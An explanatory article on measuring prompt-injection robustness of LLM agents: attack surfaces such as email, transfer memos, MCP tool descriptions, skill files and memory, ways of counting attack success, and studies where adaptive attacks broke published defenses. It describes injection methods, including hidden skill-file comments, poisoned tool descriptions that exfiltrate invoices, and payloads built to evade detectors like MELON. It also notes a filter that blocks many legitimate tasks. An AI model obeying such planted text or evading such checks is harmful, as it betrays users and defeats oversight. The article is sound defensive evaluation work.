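# Adaptive attacks and worst-case robustness in LLM security: how many surfaces a red team must test

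## The inputs an LLM agent reads and who can write to them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that lets it act, for example by reading a mailbox, opening a web page, editing a file or sending money. People attack these systems mostly by writing text. In a jailbreak, the user writes text meant to make the model break its developer's rules. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the agent will read while working for the user. Red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, try both and publish how often they succeed. The conclusions we can draw from these success rates depend on which text reaches the model and who could have written it.

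### One context for everything

The model can only output text, so other parts of the agent do everything else. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on agent design, describes these parts. A tool is code that the model can call, such as a file read. A skill is a document that describes a procedure and enters the model's context when the skill's description matches the task. Memory holds preferences and notes from earlier sessions. The harness is the software that connects these parts. It picks which skills and memories to show the model, presents the tools, runs whatever call the model returns, and appends the result before asking for the next step.

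*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the agent's cycle into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and a request from the user. It may fetch documents from a knowledge base and may reason about what to do. The model then names a tool and the arguments to call it with. The tool runs, its output goes back into the context, the single body of text the model works from, and the cycle starts again. In the formal version in *AgentSys* (2026), the context at any step holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the user's query and a record of actions and results that grows with each step.

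All of this reaches the model as one sequence. Special markers show where a system message ends and a tool's output begins, but according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), nothing else separates them. Nothing in the architecture prevents a sentence in an email from influencing the model in the same way as a sentence from the developer.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because they only predict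 the next token and have no internal distinction between "data" and "instruction". In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. Developers can make this attack harder by training the model to give some sources more weight or by marking outside text as data, but neither method guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in that text.

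### One payment, and everything the assistant reads

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the deposit for a team retreat. The venue has emailed the amount, the date is in the calendar, and the bank details are on the venue's website.

Before the request arrives, the harness has already loaded the system prompt, the descriptions of the email, calendar, browser and payment tools, perhaps a skill document on how the company pays invoices, and the assistant's memory of the user. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) reproduces a personal-agent setup whose context files include agent instructions, a persona, a user profile, tool documentation and long-term memory. After the request arrives, the assistant opens the venue's email, the calendar entry and the web page. It may also check recent transactions to see whether somebody has already paid. By the time it calls the payment tool, about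 a dozen pieces of text, only one of them typed by the user, could have influenced where the money goes.

Several of these inputs are open to strangers. Anyone with the address can send an email. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates more than 50 common services for attack testing, and its entry points include calendar and video-call invitations from outsiders and public reviews on shopping and travel sites. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 surfaces in its testbed for tool-using agents. Some are easy to overlook, including a feedback column in a shared spreadsheet, a landlord's notice saved as a file, and the memo field of an incoming bank transfer. A stranger can get text to the payment assistant through that memo field by sending a very small amount of money.

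Tool descriptions are harder for an attacker to reach, and it is less clear whether an agent should trust them. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The supplier runs a server that provides a name and a plain-language description for each tool. The agent's software then puts those names and descriptions into the system prompt (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*). Wang and colleagues class tool output as untrusted and the system prompt as trusted, because the developer defines it. A tool description fits neither class, because an outside supplier writes it but it sits among the developer's instructions. The MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) classes descriptions of tool behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, which leaves open whether they should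 still be trusted after that server changes hands.

Microsoft (2026) illustrates that case with a finance team's invoice assistant, which uses an approved outside tool to check suppliers' bank details. A developer at the tool's supplier later pushes an update that keeps the tool's name and user-facing summary but adds instructions to its description. These tell the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to its next call. In some configurations a changed description triggers no new approval, so the instructions take effect at once. When an analyst asks a routine question, the answer looks normal, but the agent sends the invoice data with the tool call. Microsoft names no victim and presents this as a pattern, not an incident report. This attacker needs access to a supplier that the team already trusts. Zhang and colleagues assume a slower but easier route, in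 which the attacker publishes a malicious tool on a public marketplace and waits for someone to connect it. The tool has a name close to a popular one or a description that praises it heavily. *MalTool* (2026) adds that an installed tool inherits many of the agent's privileges, including access to its files, its memory and the user's credentials.

Skills and memory appeal to attackers partly because they look like the user's own property. *When Skills Lie* (2026) describes skill files with instructions inside HTML comments, which the model receives in the raw text but a person reviewing the rendered page can't see. An attacker can also plant text in memory without breaking into the system. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) distinguishes a direct write, where an explicit command specifies what the agent stores, from an inferred write, where the model itself selects what to keep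 from what it has read. An email that passes for a useful note about the venue's bank details could therefore be stored on Monday and retrieved on Friday as one of the assistant's own memories.

The table lists the inputs to the payment task, roughly from easiest to hardest to write to. The order is based on judgment rather than measurement, and it will vary by deployment.

| Input | Who can write to it | What it takes |
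|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone with the address | Sending a message |
| Calendar entry | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | Sending an invitation |
| Reviews or ads on a web page | Customers, advertisers | An account or a small fee |
| Transaction history | Anyone who can pay into the account | A small transfer with a memo |
| Long-term memory | The user and the agent, and through the agent the author of anything it reads | One message that the agent chooses to save |
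| Shared document | Everyone with edit rights | An invitation, or a colleague's account |
| The rest of the web page | The site's owner | Owning the site or breaking into it |
| Skill document | Its author, and anyone who can edit the project's files | Persuading a user to install it, or gaining access to the files |
| A tool's description, and whatever its server returns | The tool's supplier | Getting a new tool adopted, or taking over an existing supplier |
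| User request | The user | Being the user, or hijacking the account |
| System prompt, apart from tool descriptions | The developer | An insider, or a breach at the developer |

### The attacker decides the list

No single attacker can write to every input in the table. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and so writes the user request, which is among the hardest inputs for an outsider to control. The attacker can also upload files or edit the assistant's memory at leisure. In an indirect injection, the user is honest and the attacker can't change the request, so the attacker has to use the inputs that people other than the user can write to.

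How well an agent resists attacks can depend on whether the attacker is a third party or the user. Chen and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and harness against both. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the OpenClaw harness, third-party attacks succeeded in 41.7% of cases and user attacks in 59.6%. With Gemini 3 Pro in Google's agent kit, third-party attacks succeeded in 55.7% of cases and user attacks in 47.9%. The DeepSeek agent therefore did better against third parties, and the Gemini agent did better against users. The two sets of tasks had different malicious goals, so not all of the gap between each agent's two rates comes from the attacker's position.

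Indirect attackers also differ in which inputs they can write to. Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the content of an email or a file but not the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues assume one who runs a tool server and can therefore add text to the system prompt through the tool descriptions. The phrase "tool output" also covers two situations. A stranger whose email arrives through a legitimate email tool controls only that message, while a hostile supplier controls the tool's description and everything it returns. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tests both the output and the description of a tool that the attacker controls.

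### Terms for describing a test

A surface is one kind of input that an attacker may be able to write to, and each row of the table lists one. The payload is the adversarial text, such as a sentence claiming that the venue has changed banks and giving a new account number. The placement is the surface that holds the payload and the position within that surface. Guo and colleagues write an injection as I = (c, ℓ), where c is the content and ℓ = (s, p) is the placement, with s for the surface and p for the position (start, middle or end). Moving the sentence from the last line of the email to the middle of the web page changes the placement but not the payload.

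A static attack uses a payload written before its author knew what defense it would face. For example, a tester might send the payment assistant a well-known template from a published collection. In an adaptive attack, the tester tailors the payload to the particular defense. If the assistant's filter stops messages that mention bank accounts, the tester rewrites the payload as an invoice correction, checks the result, and tries again. Wang and colleagues found that evaluations of defenses still rely mainly on hand-made attacks, although 14 of the 37 attack papers they collected automate the search for a payload.

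A payload adapted to one agent may be reused as a static attack on another. Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker refine its attempts for up to ten rounds against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, with feedback on whether that agent had missed the planted text or rejected it. They then replayed the successful attacks unchanged on the agents under test. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 was the most robust of the capable agents against users' attacks, 26.9% of which succeeded, but an attacker who tuned the attacks to it might well succeed more often.

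A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can write to and can observe, and what resources they have. For the payment assistant, the attacker might be a stranger who knows the user's address, can send five emails (the attempt budget), sees any replies, and has no access to the model's internals.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is carried out. Sakib and colleagues write it as an average,

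ASR = (1/N) · Σ yⱼ,

where N is the number of cases and yⱼ is 1 if the attack in case j succeeded and 0 if it failed. If 30 of 200 planted emails lead to a payment into the wrong account, the ASR is 15%. Suppose, though, that the assistant opened only 120 of those emails. Guo and colleagues mostly report a conditional ASR, which counts only the runs in which the agent actually read the payload, and here that would be 30 out of 120, or 25%. The lower figure describes how often the whole system failed in the test, and the higher one how the model behaves once the text is in front of it.

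Suppose a test report on the payment assistant gives an ASR of 2% for payloads in emails, and nobody attacked the calendar, the web page, the memo field or the tool descriptions. The 2% may not hold for those other inputs. Sakib and colleagues observe that benchmarks typically attack through a single surface and then present the result as a property of the model. Results can differ between surfaces even though the same model reads every input in the same context, because developers train models to weigh sources differently and a filter on incoming mail does nothing about a tool description. Attackers can also spread their work over several inputs. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated cases, an email adds a to-do item that changes the user's emergency contact, a Slack message adds another that sends a deposit to the emergency contact, and a calendar note contains an instruction to work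 through the list. Each request looks harmless by itself, but together they send the deposit to the new contact.

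## What "worst-case robustness" can mean

Worst-case robustness means that no attacker, however skilled or well placed, can make the agent misbehave. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measure it against the strongest possible attacker, who tailors the attack to the defense and faces no artificial limit on computing power. Cryptographers similarly define security against every attacker who satisfies a stated assumption, such as a running time that grows only polynomially. For an agent, "every attacker" combines several choices, and a tester can narrow any of them without noticing.

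### The full claim

An attack case pairs one user task with one attacker goal, such as paying the retreat deposit while a stranger tries to redirect the money. Let y(j, s, p, c, t) be 1 if the attacker reaches the goal in case j on attempt t, using payload c at position p of surface s, and 0 otherwise. The full claim is then

for all j ∈ J, s ∈ S, p ∈ P, c ∈ C and t ≤ B: y(j, s, p, c, t) = 0.

Here J is the set of attack cases, S the surfaces that the attacker can write to, P the positions within them, C the possible payloads and B the attempt budget. A single successful attack disproves the claim. If a tester narrows one of these sets, the claim becomes weaker, and an agent can satisfy it while failing the full claim.

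| What the tester narrows | What the test can then support | An attack it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Nobody can redirect the deposit | Making the assistant forward the user's invoices |
| Surfaces | No email can redirect a payment | The same sentence in a transfer memo |
| Positions | No sentence at the end of an email can do it | The same sentence at the start |
| Payloads | None of fifty published templates works | A payload written for this assistant |
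| Attempts | No payload works the first time | Sending it again |

Repeated attempts matter because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so a payload that fails once may work on another try. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with twenty tries would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The claim covers every payload in C, however an attacker finds it. Static tests and adaptive attacks therefore test the same claim. A static test checks a short list taken from C, and an adaptive attack searches the rest of C more efficiently.

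The budget B is the easiest part to abuse. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue against artificially capping an attacker's computation. They don't count a defense as more robust because it takes ten seconds to break instead of one. Nasr and colleagues likewise don't consider a defense secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can beat it in a day. A cap on attempts is more defensible when something outside the test enforces it. A stranger might get five emails through before the user blocks the address, so B = 5 is reasonable for emails to the real assistant. But the stranger could still rehearse thousands of times on a private copy of a similar assistant, and B shouldn't limit those rehearsals.

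### Four ways to count successes

Testers report failure rates because a yes-or-no answer to the full claim would be the same for an agent that fails once in a thousand cases and one that fails every time. With several surfaces, the rate depends on whether the tester picks the attacker's best surface for each case or the single surface that works best on average across all cases.

Let yⱼₛ be 1 if the attack in case j succeeds through surface s, with the payload, position and number of attempts fixed by the test. With N cases and K surfaces, the success rate on one surface is ASRₛ = (1/N) · Σⱼ yⱼₛ, and four summaries are possible:

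- Mean ASR = (1/K) · Σₛ ASRₛ
- Worst-surface ASR = maxₛ ASRₛ
- Any-surface ASR = (1/N) · Σⱼ maxₛ yⱼₛ
- Combined ASR = (1/N) · Σⱼ max_T yⱼ,T

In the last formula, T is any set of one or more surfaces that the attacker writes to at the same time. The four figures therefore never decrease from the top of the list to the bottom.

Take ten attack cases and three surfaces, where 1 marks a success:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | ASR |
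|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Surface B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Surface C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Any surface | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |

In the same thirty results, the attack success rate averages 27% and reaches 40% on the worst surface, while the attacker succeeds through at least one surface in 70% of cases. Surface C looks almost harmless by itself, but the attacker succeeds through it in a case where attacks through A and B both fail.

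Readers can't calculate the 70% from the three surface rates alone. If A's and C's successes had all fallen within B's four cases, the any-surface ASR would be 40%, and with no overlap it would be 80%. Readers can work out the figure only if testers run the same cases on every surface and publish the result for each case.

The gap between the worst surface and any surface can be far larger than this. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives the extreme case for attacks on image classifiers. Suppose there are n images and n attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on exactly one image, different for each attack. Each attack then has a success rate of 1/n, or 1% with a hundred images, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each image succeeds on all of them.

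The worst-case figure also depends on how finely a tester divides the cases before taking the maximum. Sakib and colleagues take the larger of two surface rates separately for each model and task suite, and they call the result a descriptive upper envelope, not an attack. Averaged over suites, that figure falls between the worst-surface ASR and the any-surface ASR, because the maximum can come from a different surface in each suite but not in each case.

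Cases 8 to 10 in the example resist attacks on each surface alone, but they may not resist an attack spread over several. Chen and colleagues simulated such an attack, in which three messages together redirected a deposit. If a similar attack succeeded on case 8, the combined ASR would be 80%.

Combining attacks doesn't always help the attacker. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied attackers who alter an image in more than one way. They proved that, against a simple linear classifier, blending two standard kinds of pixel noise is no better than using the more effective kind for each image. But blending pixel noise with a small rotation or shift beat either attack alone on their synthetic task, and they found the same contrast in neural networks trained on real images. Their attacker had to weaken each alteration to keep the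 blend within a shared limit. An attacker who plants text in both an email and a calendar entry doesn't have to weaken either, which suggests that combining attacks can help more against agents.

### Which attacker each figure describes

The mean ASR fits an attacker who must commit to one surface and is equally likely to choose any of them, not knowing which is weak. Few real attackers choose this way. A stranger will usually send an email because it is easy, so the relevant figure is the ASR for email, or an average weighted by how often attackers use each surface. Tramèr and Boneh define both an average over kinds of attack and a rate for an attacker who picks the worst kind for each input. They consider the average useful for studying trade-offs and the worst-case rate the more natural measure for security.

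The worst-surface ASR applies to an attacker who knows which surface is weakest overall and uses it every time. The attacker might have learned this from a published comparison or from attacking the same model in another product.

The any-surface ASR is the right figure for an attacker who can try every surface on the same target. It also fits an attacker who tries only once on the real agent but has rehearsed on a faithful copy. Goodfellow makes this point about image classifiers. A service may ban accounts that seem to be experimenting, but an attacker with a copy of the model can experiment privately and submit only an attack that worked. He also describes attackers who can't do this, such as one who sees the input only at the last moment and has no time to compare attacks. Randomness is another obstacle, since a payload that worked on the copy may fail on the real agent.

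Many attackers fall between these types. Guo and colleagues model an attacker who can try B different placements without feedback between tries and succeeds if any of them works. With B = 1, the result depends entirely on how well the attacker guesses. When B covers every surface and position, guessing no longer matters and the result is an any-placement ASR.

These figures should cover only surfaces that the attacker in question can write to. If one attacker controls the email and another controls the tool server, an any-surface ASR over both surfaces describes a defender who faces both attackers, or two attackers who cooperate.

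*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) objects to worst-case measures in general because they favor a defense that works completely on some inputs over one that works partly on all of them. Suppose one filter stops 99 of every 100 payloads in each of ten cases, and another stops every payload in three cases and none in the other seven. If the attacker can use any payload, the first filter fails in 100% of cases and the second in 70%. If the attacker sends one payload chosen at random, the first fails 1% of the time and the second still fails 70% of the time. The objection therefore weakens as the attacker can make more attempts. A developer can show readers both situations by reporting results at several attempt budgets.

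### When the agent never reads the payload

An attack can fail because the model resists the payload or because the agent never opens the file that contains it. For a placement ℓ,

overall ASR(ℓ) = Pr(agent reads the payload | ℓ) × conditional ASR(ℓ),

since a payload that the agent never reads can't succeed. For the 200 planted emails in the earlier example, that is 60% × 25% = 15%.

The reading rate can vary widely between files. Guo and colleagues began each coding task by telling the agent to look over the project, including any documentation, but Gemini-3.1-Pro opened the two main documentation files, README and TODO, in under 5% of its runs, compared with 77–88% for code and data files. It often complied when it did read a payload in the documentation, though Guo and colleagues caution that this compliance rate is unstable because there were so few readings. Even if the rate were 80%,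 the overall ASR for documentation would be below 4%. A data file that the agent opened in 80% of runs would reach an overall ASR of 4% with a conditional ASR of just 5%.

The overall ASR is the right figure for deciding whether to deploy an agent on a given kind of task, provided that the agent reads the same kinds of text as it did in the test. The conditional ASR is better for comparing how models treat text once it is in their context. It is also safer to use when the text an agent reads may change, for instance because the developer plans a new harness or an attacker can write a subject line that gets an email opened. The two figures are almost the same for tool descriptions in agents that load every description before the task begins.

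If an agent opens the README only when it is stuck, the conditional rate may not predict how it would behave if it opened the file every time. Testers also can't combine conditional rates into an any-surface ASR, because the set of runs in which the agent read the payload differs for each surface. To calculate that, they need the overall outcome of each case on each surface.

Attacks can fail in different ways even when the agent reads the payload. In the tool-use tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o ignored the payload in 81.3% of these failures, explicitly refused it in 0.7%, and tried but failed to carry out the instruction in the rest. GPT-5.4 ignored the payload in 66.8% and refused it in 33.2%. A payload that the model ignored may need only better wording, so a low conditional ASR is not by itself evidence that a safeguard is working.

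### A counting rule from image classification

The any-surface ASR applies a rule that researchers developed for image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. An attacker changes the pixels slightly so that the classifier mislabels the picture. Papers on defenses used to list an error rate for each attack, and a careful reader would take the highest. Goodfellow proposed picking the most successful attack for each image before averaging, a method he called attack bundling. He noted that the principle was already common in computer security. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommended the same rule in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, partly because it prevents stalemates in which defense A does better against one attack and defense B against another. They added that the comparison works only if both defenses face the same threat model.

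*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) turned the rule into a standard test called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 classifiers with published defenses and no random component. For 48 of them, robust accuracy (the share of images that the classifier labels correctly despite every attack) was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower.

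Testing with a single attack can badly overstate robustness. One defended classifier kept 89.48% robust accuracy against one of the four attacks and 0% against another. On a second classifier, the strongest single attack left 29.10% and the four together left 26.93%, because they succeeded on different images. Usually the gain from pooling was tiny, as with a classifier that went from 59.54% to 59.53%. Carlini and colleagues remark that the strongest single attack often comes close to the worst case for each image. This is weak evidence about agents, because all four attacks search the same set of altered images, whereas each surface of an agent gives the attacker a different set of inputs.

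Separate attacks can also miss what a joint search would find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) builds a single search that uses information from every permitted kind of image change, because it may be stronger than separate searches for each kind. An any-surface ASR compiled by testing each surface separately is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

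The counting rule and the case for varied attacks both carry over to agents, but the well-defined setting of the image tests does not. An image attacker starts with one input, x, and may submit only an altered version z that satisfies d(x, z) ≤ ε, where d measures the size of the change and ε is the largest change allowed. In many of Croce and Hein's tests, each color value could move by at most 8 steps out of 255. This limit defines the region that attack software must search, and sometimes makes it possible to prove a result for the whole region. For one classifier of handwritten digits, robust accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true figure lay within that 0.64-point range.

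Agents have several inputs and no natural bound ε on how much an attacker can change. An attacker can write a whole email from scratch, at any length, and it doesn't have to resemble one the user was expecting. Even if a tester limited payloads to 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible payloads, so the tester could only sample them. The tester can try every placement, though, because an assistant with a dozen surfaces and three positions in each has only 36.

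## The case for testing every surface the attacker can write to

A red team can cover 36 placements. The usual reason for doing so comes from computer security, where engineers judge a defense by the strongest attacker it might face. That attacker chooses where to write as well as what to write. By this standard, a developer who says that an agent resists prompt injection is making a claim about every surface the attacker can write to.

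### An attacker who knows the design

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A defender should assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense except perhaps a small secret, such as a key. The secret must be easy to replace after a leak, and the attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. A fixed set of random numbers added to the model's output wouldn't qualify, because an attacker could recover them by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

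An attacker who knows the design of an agent's defense knows which text it inspects. Suppose the payment assistant's filter scans only incoming mail. An attacker who knows this will try the calendar or the memo field before putting much effort into rewording emails. Choosing an unguarded surface is therefore one way to adapt an attack to a defense.

The cryptographic definition of security limits the attacker's resources but not the method, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. A similar definition for agents would cover every surface the attacker can write to, including those nobody has thought to attack through.

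As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an attacker has to find only one way past a defense, while the defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing doesn't help the defender much. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes. An attacker who searches for the failure deliberately is far more likely to find it.

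### Image defenses and the attacks built for them

Research on image classifiers showed that a failed attack can make a weak defense look secure. Most attacks on these classifiers follow the gradient, a calculation of how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. The researchers recovered or approximated the gradient and broke six of these seven defenses completely and the other partially.

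One of the six resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack over many more random settings "computationally impossible". Athalye and his coauthors averaged the gradient over random settings, and accuracy fell to 0%. The two defenses that held up used adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on adversarial images. Even the better one classified only 47% of images correctly under attack.

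Defenders responded by testing their work against adaptive attacks, with the share doing so rising from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defenses and got past all of them, although the designers of almost all had already tried adaptive attacks. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' and used well-known tools. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so they aren't a random sample, but they didn't drop any that proved hard to break. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be fully automated, because each one must be tailored to a specific defense.

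These attackers stayed within the limits that each defense's designers had set, such as a maximum change per pixel. Their results show that the designers had searched the permitted images badly, but they don't show what happens when an attacker gains a new kind of access. The closest image evidence on that question is about adversarial training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that this training still holds up in tests, but that its protection doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. A classifier that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels. Similarly, an agent that resists payloads in email may fail on payloads in tool descriptions, though the analogy doesn't prove that it will.

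### Eight defenses on two small agents

In what they believed was the first study of its kind, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They drew 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in tool responses, such as a product review or an email. They tested eight defenses on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six of them on one built on Llama3-8B. Some defenses detected suspicious text, others changed the prompt or paraphrased the outside text, and one retrained the model.

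For each defense, Zhan and colleagues kept the malicious instruction and optimized a string of tokens to place beside it. They had full access to the agent and the defense, so they could calculate which changes to the string made the agent more likely to call the attacker's tool. If the defense included a detector, they also optimized the string to evade it. If the defense paraphrased the input, they added a second string that led the paraphrasing model to reproduce the first.

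Without a defense, attacks succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The defenses mostly lowered these rates, and one cut the Vicuna rate to 12%. The adaptive attacks then succeeded in more than half the cases against every defense on both agents. On the Llama agent, that is more than five times the rate without a defense.

This gain came partly from optimizing the string and partly from tailoring it to the defense. Zhan and colleagues separated these effects for two defenses by also testing strings optimized with no defense in place. On the Llama agent, those strings succeeded against paraphrasing in 8% of cases, and the tailored strings in 54%. On the Vicuna agent, the rates against a filter that rejects improbable text were 24% and 76%.

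The study tested two small models and gave the attacker full access to the agent's internals, which few real attackers have. The tests began after the agent had fetched the poisoned tool response, so the results are attack success rates conditional on that retrieval. All the attacks used tool responses, and most of the detectors and prompt changes applied only to that surface. An attacker who could write to a tool's description might have avoided those defenses altogether, but the threat model excluded such attackers.

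### Twelve defenses and a common attack loop

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues released a larger study, which is also part of the USENIX Security 2026 conference. They attacked twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers.

All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes a payload, scores the system's response, selects the most promising payloads so far, and uses them to update the next proposal. The loop takes four forms:

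- In the gradient form, software calculates which token substitutions make the desired output more likely. Nasr and colleagues consider this unreliable for text and used it against only one defense.
- In the reinforcement-learning form, an attacking model writes a payload, sees the response and a score, and revises its attempt over five rounds. Training then adjusts the attacking model toward whatever scored well.
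- In the search form, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier payloads, and another model rates the results from 1 to 10. The software keeps strong payloads of different lengths and styles, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. Each search could make up to 800 queries.
- In the human form, people write the payloads themselves. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt, and shorter successful payloads earned more points.

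Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defenses in AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates a workplace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, and pairs ordinary user requests with attacker goals. Code checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for instance by looking for a transfer to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues intended researchers to add adaptive attacks, but many defenders reported results only against the static attacks that came with the environment. Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases. They used reinforcement learning against the remaining four defenses, each on a benchmark from its own literature.

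| Kind of defense | Defense | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search | 99% on three models, 47% on GPT-5 Mini |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Search | 95–100% on three models, 69% on GPT-5 Mini |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Success in every case |
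| Training | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | Search | 90% with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Search | 94% with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Search | 90% with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Search | 71% with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's substitute task |
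| Secret knowledge | MELON | Search | 76% without knowledge of the design, 95% with it (Llama 3.3 70B) |

Spotlighting marks trusted text to distinguish it from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's static attack succeeded against these defenses in as few as 1% of cases, but Nasr and colleagues report that their search raised the rate above 95% for both. Many successful payloads presented the malicious action as a required step in the user's task, so repeating the request didn't help.

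Their detailed results are less uniform than that headline. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in only 47% of cases against spotlighting and 69% against sandwiching, compared with 75% when the model had no added defense. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to overcome this resistance, but they didn't test it. The 1% starting figure also overstates the benefit of spotlighting, because it comes from a model whose developers had already trained it against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded in 28% of cases with spotlighting and 30% without it.

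The training defenses train a model on examples of attacks in the hope that it will learn to resist others. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo before the search raised it to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker often succeeded against these defenses with text that imitated a system message.

Filters are separate classifiers that check the model's input or output. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. Many successful payloads looked like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

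Attacks on secret-knowledge defenses such as MELON come closest to directly testing Kerckhoffs's principle. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the outside text as the cause and flags it. Without any description of this mechanism, the search found payloads that worked in 76% of cases. When the attacking model was given a description of MELON, it wrote payloads that took effect only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

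People did better than the automated search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every one. This comparison favors people because it sets hundreds of participants against a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The competition also shows that a low average success rate can hide a worst-case failure. In the MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without the defense. That looks like a large improvement per submission, but at least one participant still broke the defense.

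### From adapting the payload to adapting the surface

Nasr and colleagues varied the payload, the model and the search method, but not the surface. In AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built, an attack fills fixed placeholders in the data that tools return. The placeholders sit where outside text would naturally appear, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* gives email bodies and file contents as examples. Participants in the competition typed their payloads into a text box, and the software inserted them into a tool's result. In the StruQ tests, the attacker wrote a prefix to the data. Nobody attacked through a tool description, a skill document or the agent's long-term memory.

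AgentDojo's tasks differ in both the surface, such as a calendar entry or a web page, and the user's request, so a difference in success rates between tasks can't be attributed to the surface. Debenedetti and colleagues also put the injections in places the agent has to read to finish the task, so AgentDojo's success rates are close to ASRs conditional on the agent reading the injection.

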